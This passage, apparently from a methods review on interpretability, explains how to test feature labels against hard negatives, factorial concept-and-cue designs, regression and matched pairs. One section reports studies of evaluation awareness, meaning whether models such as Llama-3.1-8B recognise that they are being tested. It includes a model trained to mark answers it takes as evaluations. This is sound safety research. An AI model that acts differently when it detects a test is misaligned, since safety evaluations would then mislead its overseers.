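A network has too many features for people to read all the records, so researchers automate the job. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. A second model, which sees only the description, then predicts the feature's behaviour on new passages. In simulation scoring, it predicts the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In detection scoring, it only identifies which passages activate the feature.

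Random passages where the feature doesn't fire are the usual comparison, but they hardly distinguish a concept from its cue. Suppose a feature fires on exactly those of the first section's thousand texts that contain "wait", and the two competing descriptions are "reasoning" and "the word 'wait'". The scoring model gets 50 texts on which the feature fires and 50 on which it doesn't. On average, "reasoning" gives the wrong prediction for one text in each group, so it scores 98% while "the word 'wait'" scores 100%. The scoring model's own mistakes would easily hide that gap. In ordinary web text, random passages where the feature doesn't fire would expose even fewer errors, because most passages contain neither reasoning nor "wait".

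*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) objects that such labels describe what the examples have in common rather than what the feature represents. Its method instead adds the feature's direction to a language model's activations and trains the model to describe the feature. But the training uses labels that other models inferred from top examples, so if those labels confuse concepts with cues, the new ones probably will too.

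### The 2023 audit of neuron labels

Huang and colleagues showed that random negatives can badly inflate a label's score. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scored each label by simulation. Each score came from ten passages, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8.

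Huang and colleagues tested each label in two ways. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for passages on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label. The neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fit the label, and only 50% of what it fired on fit the label, which gives an average F1 score of 0.56. For labels about the form of words, such as spelling, the neuron fired on 78% of the phrases that fit, compared with 62% for other labels.

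A wrong label can still get a high original score if random passages rarely contain the text that would reveal the error. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that five random passages include one is 0.05%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of the two years. Within the sample, the original scores had almost no relation to F1 (a correlation of −0.1), but this evidence is weakened by the fact that every neuron in the sample had a high original score.

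Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network used the neurons as their labels suggested. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" and replaced the neurons' values with those from the same prompt about another country. If the model uses these neurons to represent the country, it should then name the other country's capital. They tested groups of neurons whose labels shared a topic, such as numbers, verbs or places, on two tasks per group, with 256 pairs of prompts per task.

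Choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for labels about numbers. Even those did much worse than choosing the neurons whose activations correlated best with the relevant tokens. In the first layer, the best-correlated 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, so correlation found influential neurons where the labels had not. Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's answer on any task tested. These failed swaps are weaker evidence against any one label than the 64% and 50% figures, because a neuron could respond to places, as its label says, but have too little influence alone to change the answer, or it could matter in a task that wasn't tested.

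### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a text on which the feature is silent even though a plausible description predicts it should fire. In the "wait" example, suppose all 50 silent texts are arguments that don't contain the word. The description "reasoning" now fits 49 of the 50 active texts and all 50 silent ones, so its AUROC is 0.49, while "the word 'wait'" still has an AUROC of 1.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, built a labelling method around this idea. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore features that have several meanings. They search for negative examples by similarity, which lets them test each label against sentences close to the ones it covers. They report that this stricter evaluation exposed biases in existing methods, and that explanations with a fixed structure and a tree-based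 procedure for writing them gave better labels.

Delisle and Tan found that labels scored lower against hard negatives, which were passages where the feature did not fire but another feature with a similar direction did. They scored labels for 100 randomly chosen SAE features in each of eight models. When a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model scored them, AUROC averaged 0.79 against random negatives and 0.68 against hard ones. When Qwen and Mistral swapped roles, the averages were 0.76 and 0.68. Using hard negatives thus removed between 30% and 40% of the labels' advantage over guessing.

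A drop like this shows that the label is too broad, but not what a better one would be. If the similar feature detects "hold on", the hard negatives help separate "wait" from other hesitations but provide no evidence about reasoning. To find a better label, someone has to look at the negatives that the label wrongly matched and work out what they lack.

Sometimes no description fits a feature. The labels for the 100 features whose removal most damaged GPT-2's predictions scored 0.47 even against random negatives, slightly worse than guessing. Delisle and Tan trace this to a few enormous activation values that dominate one direction. The SAE uses many features to reproduce that direction, and these features differ between training runs. When they trained the SAE with that direction removed, the labels for the 100 features chosen in the same way scored 0.73. A feature that appears important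 but has no sensible reading may therefore be an artefact, so the list of rival readings should include "neither the concept nor the cue".

### Sensitivity

Hard negatives test whether a description covers too much. Another test measures how often a feature fails to activate on texts that closely resemble ones that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did this without writing a description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen passages that activate a feature, had it write ten more like them, and counted how many of the ten activated the feature.

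They applied this to a very wide SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with good automated labels (scores of at least 0.9), 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. The writing model didn't cause these failures, since people judged 79% of a sample of failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of real examples mixed in as a check. The share of insensitive features may be higher in general, because the selection kept only 2,061 of 10,000 features, leaving out rare ones and those that needed a longer context.

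An investigator comparing rival readings learns more from the individual failures than from the score. Suppose the model writes ten passages of reasoning, six of them contain "wait", and the feature fires on exactly those six. The sensitivity is 0.6, and the four failures make the cue obvious. A sensitivity of 1 is ambiguous, because a model imitating fifteen passages full of "wait" may well put "wait" into all ten new ones, and a feature that only detects the word would then fire on all ten.

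A label's score also depends on how researchers compute it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that scores on four common measures do not reflect stable properties of the features, because choices in the evaluation procedure also affect them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with random components can score 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Two descriptions of a feature are comparable only if the same models score both on the same passages. A high score alone is a reason to list a description as a candidate, but not to stop looking for other candidates.

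### Features that signal an absence

Every method so far looks for something that the activating texts contain. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, point out that a neuron can also fire because something is missing. The neuron needs only a positive input from another source and a negative weight from a detector of the missing thing. Its top examples then contain whatever drives the positive input, but not the thing whose absence matters.

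Their remedy is to look at the inputs with the lowest values. In image classifiers, they took the 100 images that most activated each channel and pasted a small patch into a corner. In one network, VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch from the channel's least-activating images. For units that set negative values to zero, as many neurons and SAE units do, an investigator has to read the value before the cut-off, because afterwards a strongly suppressed unit looks the same as an idle one.

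A network can use the absence of a cue as evidence, and a correction that overlooks this can leave the network relying on the cue. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a colourful patch. A standard correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. The corrected network still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, and it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that did have patches. Penalising both uses raised that share to 43%.

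The search can also miss a feature that responds to the absence of a cue. Suppose a feature's value rises by 1 when a text contains reasoning and falls by 1 when it contains "wait", as it might if the feature represents reasoning without doubt. In the thousand texts, its average would be only 0.04 higher with reasoning than without. Anyone ranking features by that difference would overlook it, although it responds strongly to both properties.

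### One property behind an apparent mixture

When the examples fall into two groups, the feature may represent two unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it to illustrate the view that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs, which makes them poor units for humans trying to understand the network.

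Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish that view, now thinks it was mostly mistaken. The essay describes neurons growing during training the way a branch puts out smaller branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step follows from the one before, though a list of the neuron's top examples would look like an odd mixture of spelling and home improvement. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function and about 7% have two related ones.

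Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold for "one thing". In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact. That finding is more relevant to how many neurons one has to read to follow a model than to whether each neuron has a single job.

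If Cammarata is right about growth, a feature can represent both the concept and the cue. It could begin as a detector of "wait", extend to "hold on" and "hmm", and end up firing on self-correction in any words. It would still fire on the bare word "wait" because it began as a detector of that word. If the developers have published versions of the model from earlier in training, an investigator can check for this by running the same texts through each version.

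An imaginative reader can find something in common between almost any two groups, so a proposed broader property should be tested on inputs that nobody has looked at yet. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article, describes such a test. If the cat-and-car neuron represented sleekness, it should also activate on snakes and ferrets, and it didn't. This rules out sleekness, but not every other property that cats and cars might share. In another case, the prediction succeeded. Huang and colleagues studied a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When they replaced the adjectives with their opposites, the neuron responded about as strongly to big changes, as the broader reading "the size of a change" would predict.

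### Adjusting for the cue by regression

With a list of rivals in hand, an investigator can get a provisional answer from the same natural text by fitting the concept and the cue together:

value = γ + αC + βK + noise.

As before, C is 1 when the concept is present and K is 1 when the cue is. Least squares estimates α, the change in the feature's value that goes with the concept when the cue stays the same, and β, the change that goes with the cue when the concept stays the same. The regression can also include length, position and the other recorded cues.

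Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, apply the idea to whole layers. They call their method an encoding probe because it predicts activations from properties, whereas an ordinary probe predicts a property from activations. They fit a regression on several sets of properties, refit it without one set, and measure how much more of the variation goes unexplained. One of their questions is a concept-and-cue problem, because many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category and a probe for grammar might therefore be detecting the word's identity instead.

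In the text model BERT and two versions of the speech model wav2vec2, leaving out either grammar or word identity increased the unexplained variation, and word identity mattered more. Shen and colleagues conclude that grammar contributes independently. However, their grammar set also includes the word's position and the sentence's length, two of the usual cues, which could explain part of this effect. They also caution that richer sets of properties tend to look more important, and that the method can't show what the network uses.

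The encoding probe also shows that an ordinary probe may detect a property that explains little of the variation in a layer's activations. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec2 to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from its top layers, although speech sounds explained almost none of the variation there.

Regression has two weaknesses that matter especially for a concept and its cue. The first is that it is sensitive to label errors. A program can find the word "wait" without mistakes, but someone has to judge whether a text contains reasoning. Suppose the feature is a perfect concept detector and a random 2% of the concept labels are wrong. In the thousand texts, the labels and the cue now each agree with the true concept 98% of the time. The regression therefore gives each a coefficient of about 0.5, and the perfect concept detector looks like an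 even mixture. A perfect cue detector is still identified correctly, so errors in the concept labels make features look more cue-driven than they are.

The equation also assumes that the two contributions simply add up. For the thousand texts, three quite different features give the same estimates unless the investigator includes an interaction term, δCK:

| The feature responds to | α and β without interaction | α and β with interaction | δ |
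|---|---|---|---|
| an even mixture | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| either one | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | −1 |
| the two together | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

Even with perfect labels and the right equation, the answer may be too imprecise to use. The standard error of α, which measures how far the estimate would typically be off by chance, is

σ / (s√n √(1 − r²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n the number of texts, s the standard deviation of C (0.5 here) and r the correlation between concept and cue. In the thousand texts r is 0.96, so the last factor is 0.28 and the standard error is about 3.6 times what it would be if concept and cue were uncorrelated. It comes to 0.23σ. If the noise is twice as large as the concept's true effect, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 times that effect. The interaction term is worse off, with a standard error of 0.45σ, because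 it depends on just ten texts of each discordant kind.

An investigator would need almost thirteen times as much natural text to make up for the correlation. The thousand natural texts give about as precise an estimate of α as 80 texts split evenly among those with both the concept and the cue, only the concept, only the cue, and neither.

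## Building inputs that vary the concept and the cue separately

Eighty texts can match a thousand because the concept and the cue are uncorrelated when each of the four combinations gets the same number of texts. Statisticians call such a set a 2×2 factorial design. Ordinary text rarely fills the two discordant cells, so an investigator usually has to write or edit texts for them. For reasoning and the word "wait", one text per cell might look like this:

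| | "Wait" present | "Wait" absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning present | The bus leaves at 9:40 and the walk takes 15 minutes. Wait, my watch is 5 minutes slow, so I should go when it shows 9:20. | The bus leaves at 9:40 and the walk takes 15 minutes. Look, my watch is 5 minutes slow, so I should go when it shows 9:20. |
| Reasoning absent | The bus leaves at 9:40 from the stop by the bank. Wait, here it comes. | The bus leaves at 9:40 from the stop by the bank. Look, here it comes. |

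### The arithmetic of four cells

Let m₁₁ be the feature's average value on texts with both the concept and the cue, m₁₀ its average with only the concept, m₀₁ with only the cue, and m₀₀ with neither. Then

concept effect = ½[(m₁₁ − m₀₁) + (m₁₀ − m₀₀)],

cue effect = ½[(m₁₁ − m₁₀) + (m₀₁ − m₀₀)],

interaction = (m₁₁ − m₀₁) − (m₁₀ − m₀₀).

The concept effect and the cue effect are called main effects. The concept effect is how much the concept raises the feature's value, averaged over texts with and without the cue. The interaction is how much more the concept raises it when the cue is present than when it is absent. In the earlier regression, the concept effect is α + δ/2, the cue effect is β + δ/2 and the interaction is δ.

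As in the regression, only the interaction distinguishes an even mixture from a feature that fires on either property or one that fires only on both together. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effects takes four times as many texts. With n texts split evenly and noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error is 4σ/√n for the interaction and 2σ/√n for each main effect.

An AUROC computed only on the discordant texts can miss a strong response to the cue. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, considers a score equal to C + aK, where C and K are 1 when the concept and the cue are present and 0 otherwise, and a is between 0 and 1. Every text with the concept scores at least 1 and every text without it scores at most a, so the AUROC is 1, both on all the texts and on the discordant texts alone. This is true even if a is 0.9, when the cue moves the score almost as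 much as the concept does.

### The causal concept effect

The concept effect has a causal meaning that Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) set out in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They defined

causal concept effect = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)],

where f is the output of an image classifier and E is an average over images. The "do" means that someone makes the concept present or absent and leaves everything else alone, instead of selecting images that already have it or lack it. The same definition works for a feature if f is its activation.

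In one experiment, they trained a network to tell images of a horizontal bar from images of a vertical one. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Changing a bar's colour did not change the network's answers, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an earlier method that relies on correlations, still gave colour an importance score of 1.0.

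The size of the effect depends on how common the cue is. If a share q of texts contain the cue, the effect of adding the concept is

(1 − q)(m₁₀ − m₀₀) + q(m₁₁ − m₀₁),

and a balanced design gives the answer for q = ½. A feature that fires only on reasoning and "wait" together has a concept effect of 0.5 there. In text where only 2% of passages contain "wait", its concept effect would be 0.02. It is therefore worth reporting all four averages, so that readers can work out the effect for the text they care about.

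The formula also assumes that adding the concept doesn't add the cue. But someone who adds reasoning to a text will often write "wait", and the measured effect would then include the effect of that word.

### Evaluation awareness in Llama 3.1

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved better during them than in ordinary use, so researchers have trained probes to detect when a model recognises a test. The training data usually contrasts benchmark questions with chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose.

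Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with this design:

| | Benchmark format | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations |
| Deployment | ShareGPT requests that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions | First messages that users sent to a chatbot, from the ShareGPT collection |

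The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned only from the two concordant cells, real benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT requests. A second probe learned from all four. These are the percentages of each cell that the two probes classified as evaluation at layer 24, with the effects worked out from them:

| Probe | Evaluation, benchmark | Evaluation, free-form | Deployment, benchmark | Deployment, free-form | Context effect | Format effect | Interaction |
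|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 | 2 | 97 | 4 |
| Four-cell | 98.5 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 96 | 3 | −9 |

The standard probe detects benchmark format and almost nothing else. At all five layers reported, it classified between 94.3% and 94.6% of the rewritten requests as evaluation.

Devbunova also controlled for several other cues, including length. The median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT request 113, so Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 length bins and drew as many requests as there were questions in each bin, 1,076 in all. This rules out length as an explanation for how the standard probe learned its task. It doesn't rule out length for the four-cell probe, because the MuTual lines are shorter than the other texts and the rewritten requests are slightly longer.

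The rewriting model sometimes wrote an answer as well as the question. These leaked answers hid much of the format effect. The standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94–95% afterward.

Another rewrite made the ShareGPT requests formal and impersonal but left them free-form. The standard probe classified about 0% of these as evaluation, so it was responding to the rigid layout, not the formal language.

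### What the four-cell probe may have learned

The 96-point context effect could come from the source of the texts rather than their context. The evaluation texts all come from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and the deployment texts all come from ShareGPT, so source is perfectly correlated with context. A probe that recognised the topics ShareGPT users ask about could produce the same effect. Testing it on held-out texts wouldn't reveal this, because they come from the same sources.

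The MuTual cell is the weakest part, and Devbunova calls it an approximation. The first line of a dialogue is an ordinary remark, and without the later turns that the original test depends on, it contains no sign of being a test. If a probe classifies 100% of these lines as evaluation, it is hard to argue that it detects evaluation. The standard probe classifies 0% of them as evaluation, which might be the more sensible answer.

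Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment. That counts somewhat against the four-cell probe, though a harmful request in a benchmark can look just like one from a real user.

An easy way to check how much the 96 points mean is to train a probe on an arbitrary split of the same text. The four groups of text can form two pairs by context, by format, or diagonally, with the real benchmark questions and the ordinary ShareGPT requests on the same side. No one expects the model to represent anything that matches the diagonal split. If a probe could learn it as easily as the context split, success on the context split would show only that the activations distinguish four kinds of text.

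Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused the dataset in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They report average activations for a few SAE units in Gemma 3 1B, including two that were more active on evaluation prompts than on deployment prompts:

| SAE unit | Evaluation, benchmark | Evaluation, free-form | Deployment, benchmark | Deployment, free-form | Context effect | Format effect | Interaction |
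|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 547 | 1.6 | 44.6 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 15 | −27 | −32 |
| 15800 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 5 | 6 | 12 |

Unit 547's sizeable apparent context effect comes entirely from the free-form cells, where the unit is far more active on MuTual lines than on ShareGPT requests. Rewriting those requests formally raised its average activation from 13.8 to 46.6, so changing the register without changing the context was enough to produce the whole difference.

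Unit 15800 fires on real benchmark questions but hardly at all on ShareGPT requests in the same format, so its interaction is larger than either main effect. It could represent evaluation and benchmark format together. But its top tokens include "Statements" and the Hindi word for "assertion", so it could instead represent a word these benchmarks happen to use.

Nayan and colleagues also tested probes built from a separate set of prompts, so the probes couldn't have learned Devbunova's sources. On the four-cell data, these probes reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer in ten Gemma models. This is weak evidence for a context signal, because the AUROCs averaged over layers were only 0.46 to 0.60, and picking the best of several dozen layers on the test data will produce some good scores by luck. When they asked models directly whether each text was an evaluation, the best of 32 runs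 scored 0.62. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.49, compared with 0.64 on ordinary chat transcripts. We would expect low scores if half of the evaluation cells contain no sign of an evaluation.

Nayan and colleagues tested another probe on prompts rewritten by adding instructions before or after the original text, so any cue in that text was still there. The probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, which they take as evidence of a representation that doesn't depend on format. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), Noël found that a classifier using only word counts can separate the two classes in the same collection of prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

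### When the cue is evidence for the concept

A language model can't observe whether it is being tested. It has to infer this from the text, and a multiple-choice layout is good evidence of a test. A feature that represents the model's estimate that it is being tested should therefore rise when someone reformats a ShareGPT request as an MMLU question. So an investigator can't tell from the standard probe's 94.5% whether it detects the layout or apparent tests. Distinguishing the two requires texts where other evidence outweighs the layout.

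Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, have results of this kind for a model's output. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it takes a prompt to be an evaluation. Then they varied what the system prompt told the model about its situation. These are the percentages of answers with the symbol on MMLU and on HarmBench, whose prompts are harmful requests:

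| Statement in the system prompt | MMLU | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about evaluation | 99.7 | 5.0 |
| This is an evaluation | 99.9 | 94.3 |
| This is not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The second and third rows form a 2×2 design, with a context effect of 97 points and a benchmark effect of 3, so the symbol depends mostly on context. The first row alone would suggest a response to exam questions, because the model used the layout as evidence about the context and disregarded it only when told otherwise. Donnelly and colleagues trained this behaviour into the model, so the results don't show that a model without that training has such a feature. Anyone with a candidate feature could still measure it in the same four cells. Both context statements should contain the word "evaluation", so that a feature detecting that word would respond to them equally.

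The experiment also shows that the "concept absent" cells need a careful definition. Telling the model that it was in deployment lowered the MMLU figure only from 99.7% to 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that deployment doesn't rule out evaluation, because people can test a model that is already in use. Many studies contrast evaluation with deployment, but its opposite is "not an evaluation".

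### Matched pairs

The surest way to avoid mistaking a difference in source for a difference in context is to make every combination of concept and cue from the same original texts. A matched pair is an input and its counterfactual, a copy that differs in one respect. The average difference within pairs estimates the causal concept effect if the edit changes only the concept, and the cue's effect if it changes only the cue.

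Pairs are also efficient, because whatever the two versions share cancels out. With n pairs, the standard error of the average difference is

σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n),

where ρ is the correlation between the feature's values on the two versions. Unrelated texts have ρ = 0. If ρ is 0.9, a tenth as many pairs give the same precision.

Klein used edits of this kind on probes and similar linear readouts in two language models. In one setting the concept was whether a short biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, and the cue was the person's gender. In the training data, gender agreed with occupation 90% of the time. A language model then changed the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in each test biography and left the rest alone. Klein's measure of cue sensitivity is

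average change in score when only the cue changes ÷ average gap in score between the two occupations.

A cue sensitivity of 1 means that changing the cue moves the score as far as changing the occupation does. In Qwen2.5-7B, 65 readouts were almost equally accurate, with AUROCs of about 0.99 or higher, but their cue sensitivity ranged from 0.09 to 0.42.

Editing only the concept would not have revealed such differences. Klein studied readouts of whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service, with the reviewer's opinion of the food as the cue. The most accurate readouts all showed close to the full response to edits of the service opinion (0.84 to 1.19 on the same scale), but their responses to edits of the food opinion ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

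Any edit moves activations a little, so an investigator needs placebo edits for comparison. Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically shifted scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap. Reporting the average size of the changes alongside the signed average also helps. For readouts trained on reviews where food and service opinions were uncorrelated, food edits had a typical signed effect of 0.07 in Qwen but an absolute effect of 0.25, because rises and falls partly cancelled in the signed average.

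The edits can go wrong, usually by changing the concept along with the cue. For example, replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also makes the complaint stronger. Klein had two language models judge each pair without being told which text was edited, and kept the pairs that both accepted. They accepted 93% of the gender edits but only 41% of the edits to restaurant reviews. To test the judges, Klein planted errors in some of the product reviews from another setting. Each judge missed at most 8% of the reversed opinions, but one of them, on its own, accepted more than half of the edits that clearly strengthened or weakened an opinion.

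### One wording is not enough

Even perfectly matched pairs can mislead if they all express the concept in the same words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer of each of the six models they studied, the direction separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The prompts in each pair share a format, but the evaluation prompts in the test came from a benchmark and the deployment prompts came from real chats, so the score could reflect either the difference between evaluation and deployment or the difference in format.

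Donnelly and colleagues tested four directions built from contrasting prompts, which predicted the § symbol with median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56. One direction reached 0.93 on the BBH benchmark, but every BBH prompt in the experiment began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97.

To measure how much the wording matters, Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and put all 36 pairs around identical task text. Two directions built from the same pair on different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. Noël then used each direction to score four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framings, so the choice of wording could lead someone to conclude either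 that larger models are more aware of being tested or that they are less aware.

More texts with the same wording don't help. Suppose the concept effect varies between wordings with standard deviation τ. With k wordings and n texts in total, split evenly, the variance of the estimated effect is

τ²/k + 4σ²/n.

With one wording, the uncertainty never falls below τ, no matter how many texts are used. Noël estimates that reliably comparing models takes about nine wordings under a charitable assumption and 56 evaluation framings under a stricter analysis. Interpreting a single feature also takes more than one wording, though the number needed may well be different.

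### Same wording, different meaning

Another approach keeps nearly all the words of a prompt and changes what the prompt means. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) uses it to test whether directions for emotions such as fear in Claude Sonnet 4.5 follow a prompt's meaning or its surface features. The researchers had found these directions by averaging activations over stories about each emotion. One template was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with X running from safe to dangerous doses. They measured activations along the directions at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. The activations changed with the dose, and the researchers conclude that the directions track the meaning of the prompt rather than its words or numbers.

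A detector of words like "panic" or "terror" couldn't produce this result, as those words never appear. A detector of large numbers could, if the dose template were the only one. The remedy is to add a template where a larger number means less danger, which gives another factorial design:

| | Large number | Small number |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | I just took 8000 mg of tylenol | I have 1 day of insulin left |
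| Safe | I have 90 days of insulin left | I just took 500 mg of tylenol |

A feature that follows danger should have high values in the top row, and one that follows the size of the number should have high values in the left column.

### Several cues at once

Each additional cue doubles the number of cells, so a concept with three cues needs 16. An investigator can instead use only the eight cells where an even number of the four properties (the concept and its three cues) are present. Each property is then present in half of the cells, and no two properties are correlated. However, this smaller design can't separate the concept's main effect from the three-way interaction between the cues, which is usually small, or each two-way interaction from one of the others.

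Where suitable data already exist, it can be easier to test cues one at a time. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) does this for probes trained to recognise grammatical sentences. People's judgements of whether a sentence sounds acceptable also depend on whether it is plausible, true or easy to picture, so the study tested the probes on existing datasets that vary such properties. Some of these properties affected the probes, so a further experiment tested whether a separate signal for grammar remained.

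### Cells that are nearly impossible to fill

Some combinations of concept and cue can't exist. The word "short" always starts with S, so no text can contain the word without the letter. Goyal and colleagues warn that their definition assumes one can change a concept without changing the others, which fails when two concepts exclude each other.

If one of the four combinations of concept and cue is missing, fewer conclusions are possible, but the other three still help. Suppose nobody can write a text that has the concept without the cue. If the feature doesn't fire on texts with only the cue, it represents either the concept or the combination of concept and cue. If it does fire on them, it represents either the cue or the presence of at least one of the two. An honest report would give both possibilities.

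An investigator who can't remove a cue may still be able to weaken it. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes an image design in which objects are the concept and textures are the cue. Some test images pair an object with the wrong texture, others keep the object but fade the texture, and others keep the texture but obscure most of the object. With text, an investigator could reduce the number of "wait"s from ten to five to one and check whether the feature's value also falls.

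Other cells are possible but hard to fill well. Klein tried to vary whether a comment mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people, without changing how toxic it is, by replacing the names of groups. The judges accepted only 13% of these swaps in one direction and 29% in the other, because changing the group can change the claim. For example, a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple makes a different claim once the couple is straight. The accepted pairs are a biased sample, since they are the comments where the group matters least to the meaning. An investigator who uses such swaps should report how many were accepted and limit the conclusion to texts like the accepted ones.

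If natural language has no examples of some combination of the concept and the cue, an artificial language might. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses a made-up language of 600 tokens to study how models represent words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. It divides a representation into what "walk" has in common across both uses, what it shares with other verbs, what is specific to "walk" as a verb, and what comes from the context. The first two parts are main effects, the third is an interaction, and the fourth is a remainder. The experimenters can set the strength of each part or remove it. Such a language can be used to test whether a method can separate two properties, but not to find out which of them a feature in an existing model represents.

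## Injecting the cue, paraphrasing it away and searching for counterexamples

A factorial design needs a known cue, and different features may respond to different cues. An investigator with a hundred candidate features can't write four kinds of text by hand for each one. Ma and colleagues automated the work in two stages. First, they used each feature's activations to choose its cue and inserted that cue into ordinary text. Then, for features that didn't respond, they had a language model search for texts that activate the feature without containing the concept, or contain the concept without activating the feature.

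### From 100 candidates to their strongest words

Ma and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts of written-out reasoning and 1,000 excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of general text, each at most 64 tokens long. The reasoning came from one of two datasets: s1K, which has solutions to hard mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, which covers questions on many subjects. They scored each SAE feature on each excerpt by its highest activation on any token, then kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d between the reasoning and Pile excerpts.

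For each feature, they ranked tokens by mean activation in the reasoning excerpts, and did the same for two-token and three-token phrases. They then compared 500 unmodified Pile excerpts with 500 that had some of the feature's strongest tokens inserted. They used eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, replacing random words with them, or adding one three-token phrase.

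The measure is again Cohen's d, now between the injected and untouched excerpts. If injection raises a feature's mean from 1.0 to 2.8 and the pooled standard deviation is 2, d is 0.9. Only the strongest of the eight results counted. Taking the strongest inflates the scores very little, because with 500 texts in each group the standard error of d is about 0.06, so even the strongest of eight would rarely reach 0.2 by chance.

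These totals cover the 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each lower threshold, the third column gives the equivalent chance that a randomly chosen injected text scores above a randomly chosen untouched one, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

| Shift under injection | d | Chance at the lower threshold | Features out of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
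| Large | 0.8 or more | 71% | 614 (44%) |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% | 167 (12%) |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% | 255 (18%) |
| Negligible | under 0.2, or not significant | – | 364 (26%) |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of features respond to injection, depending on the configuration. That range includes features with small shifts, for which a text with the injected cue may outscore an untouched one only 56% of the time. Counting only large shifts, the range is 23% to 66% of features.

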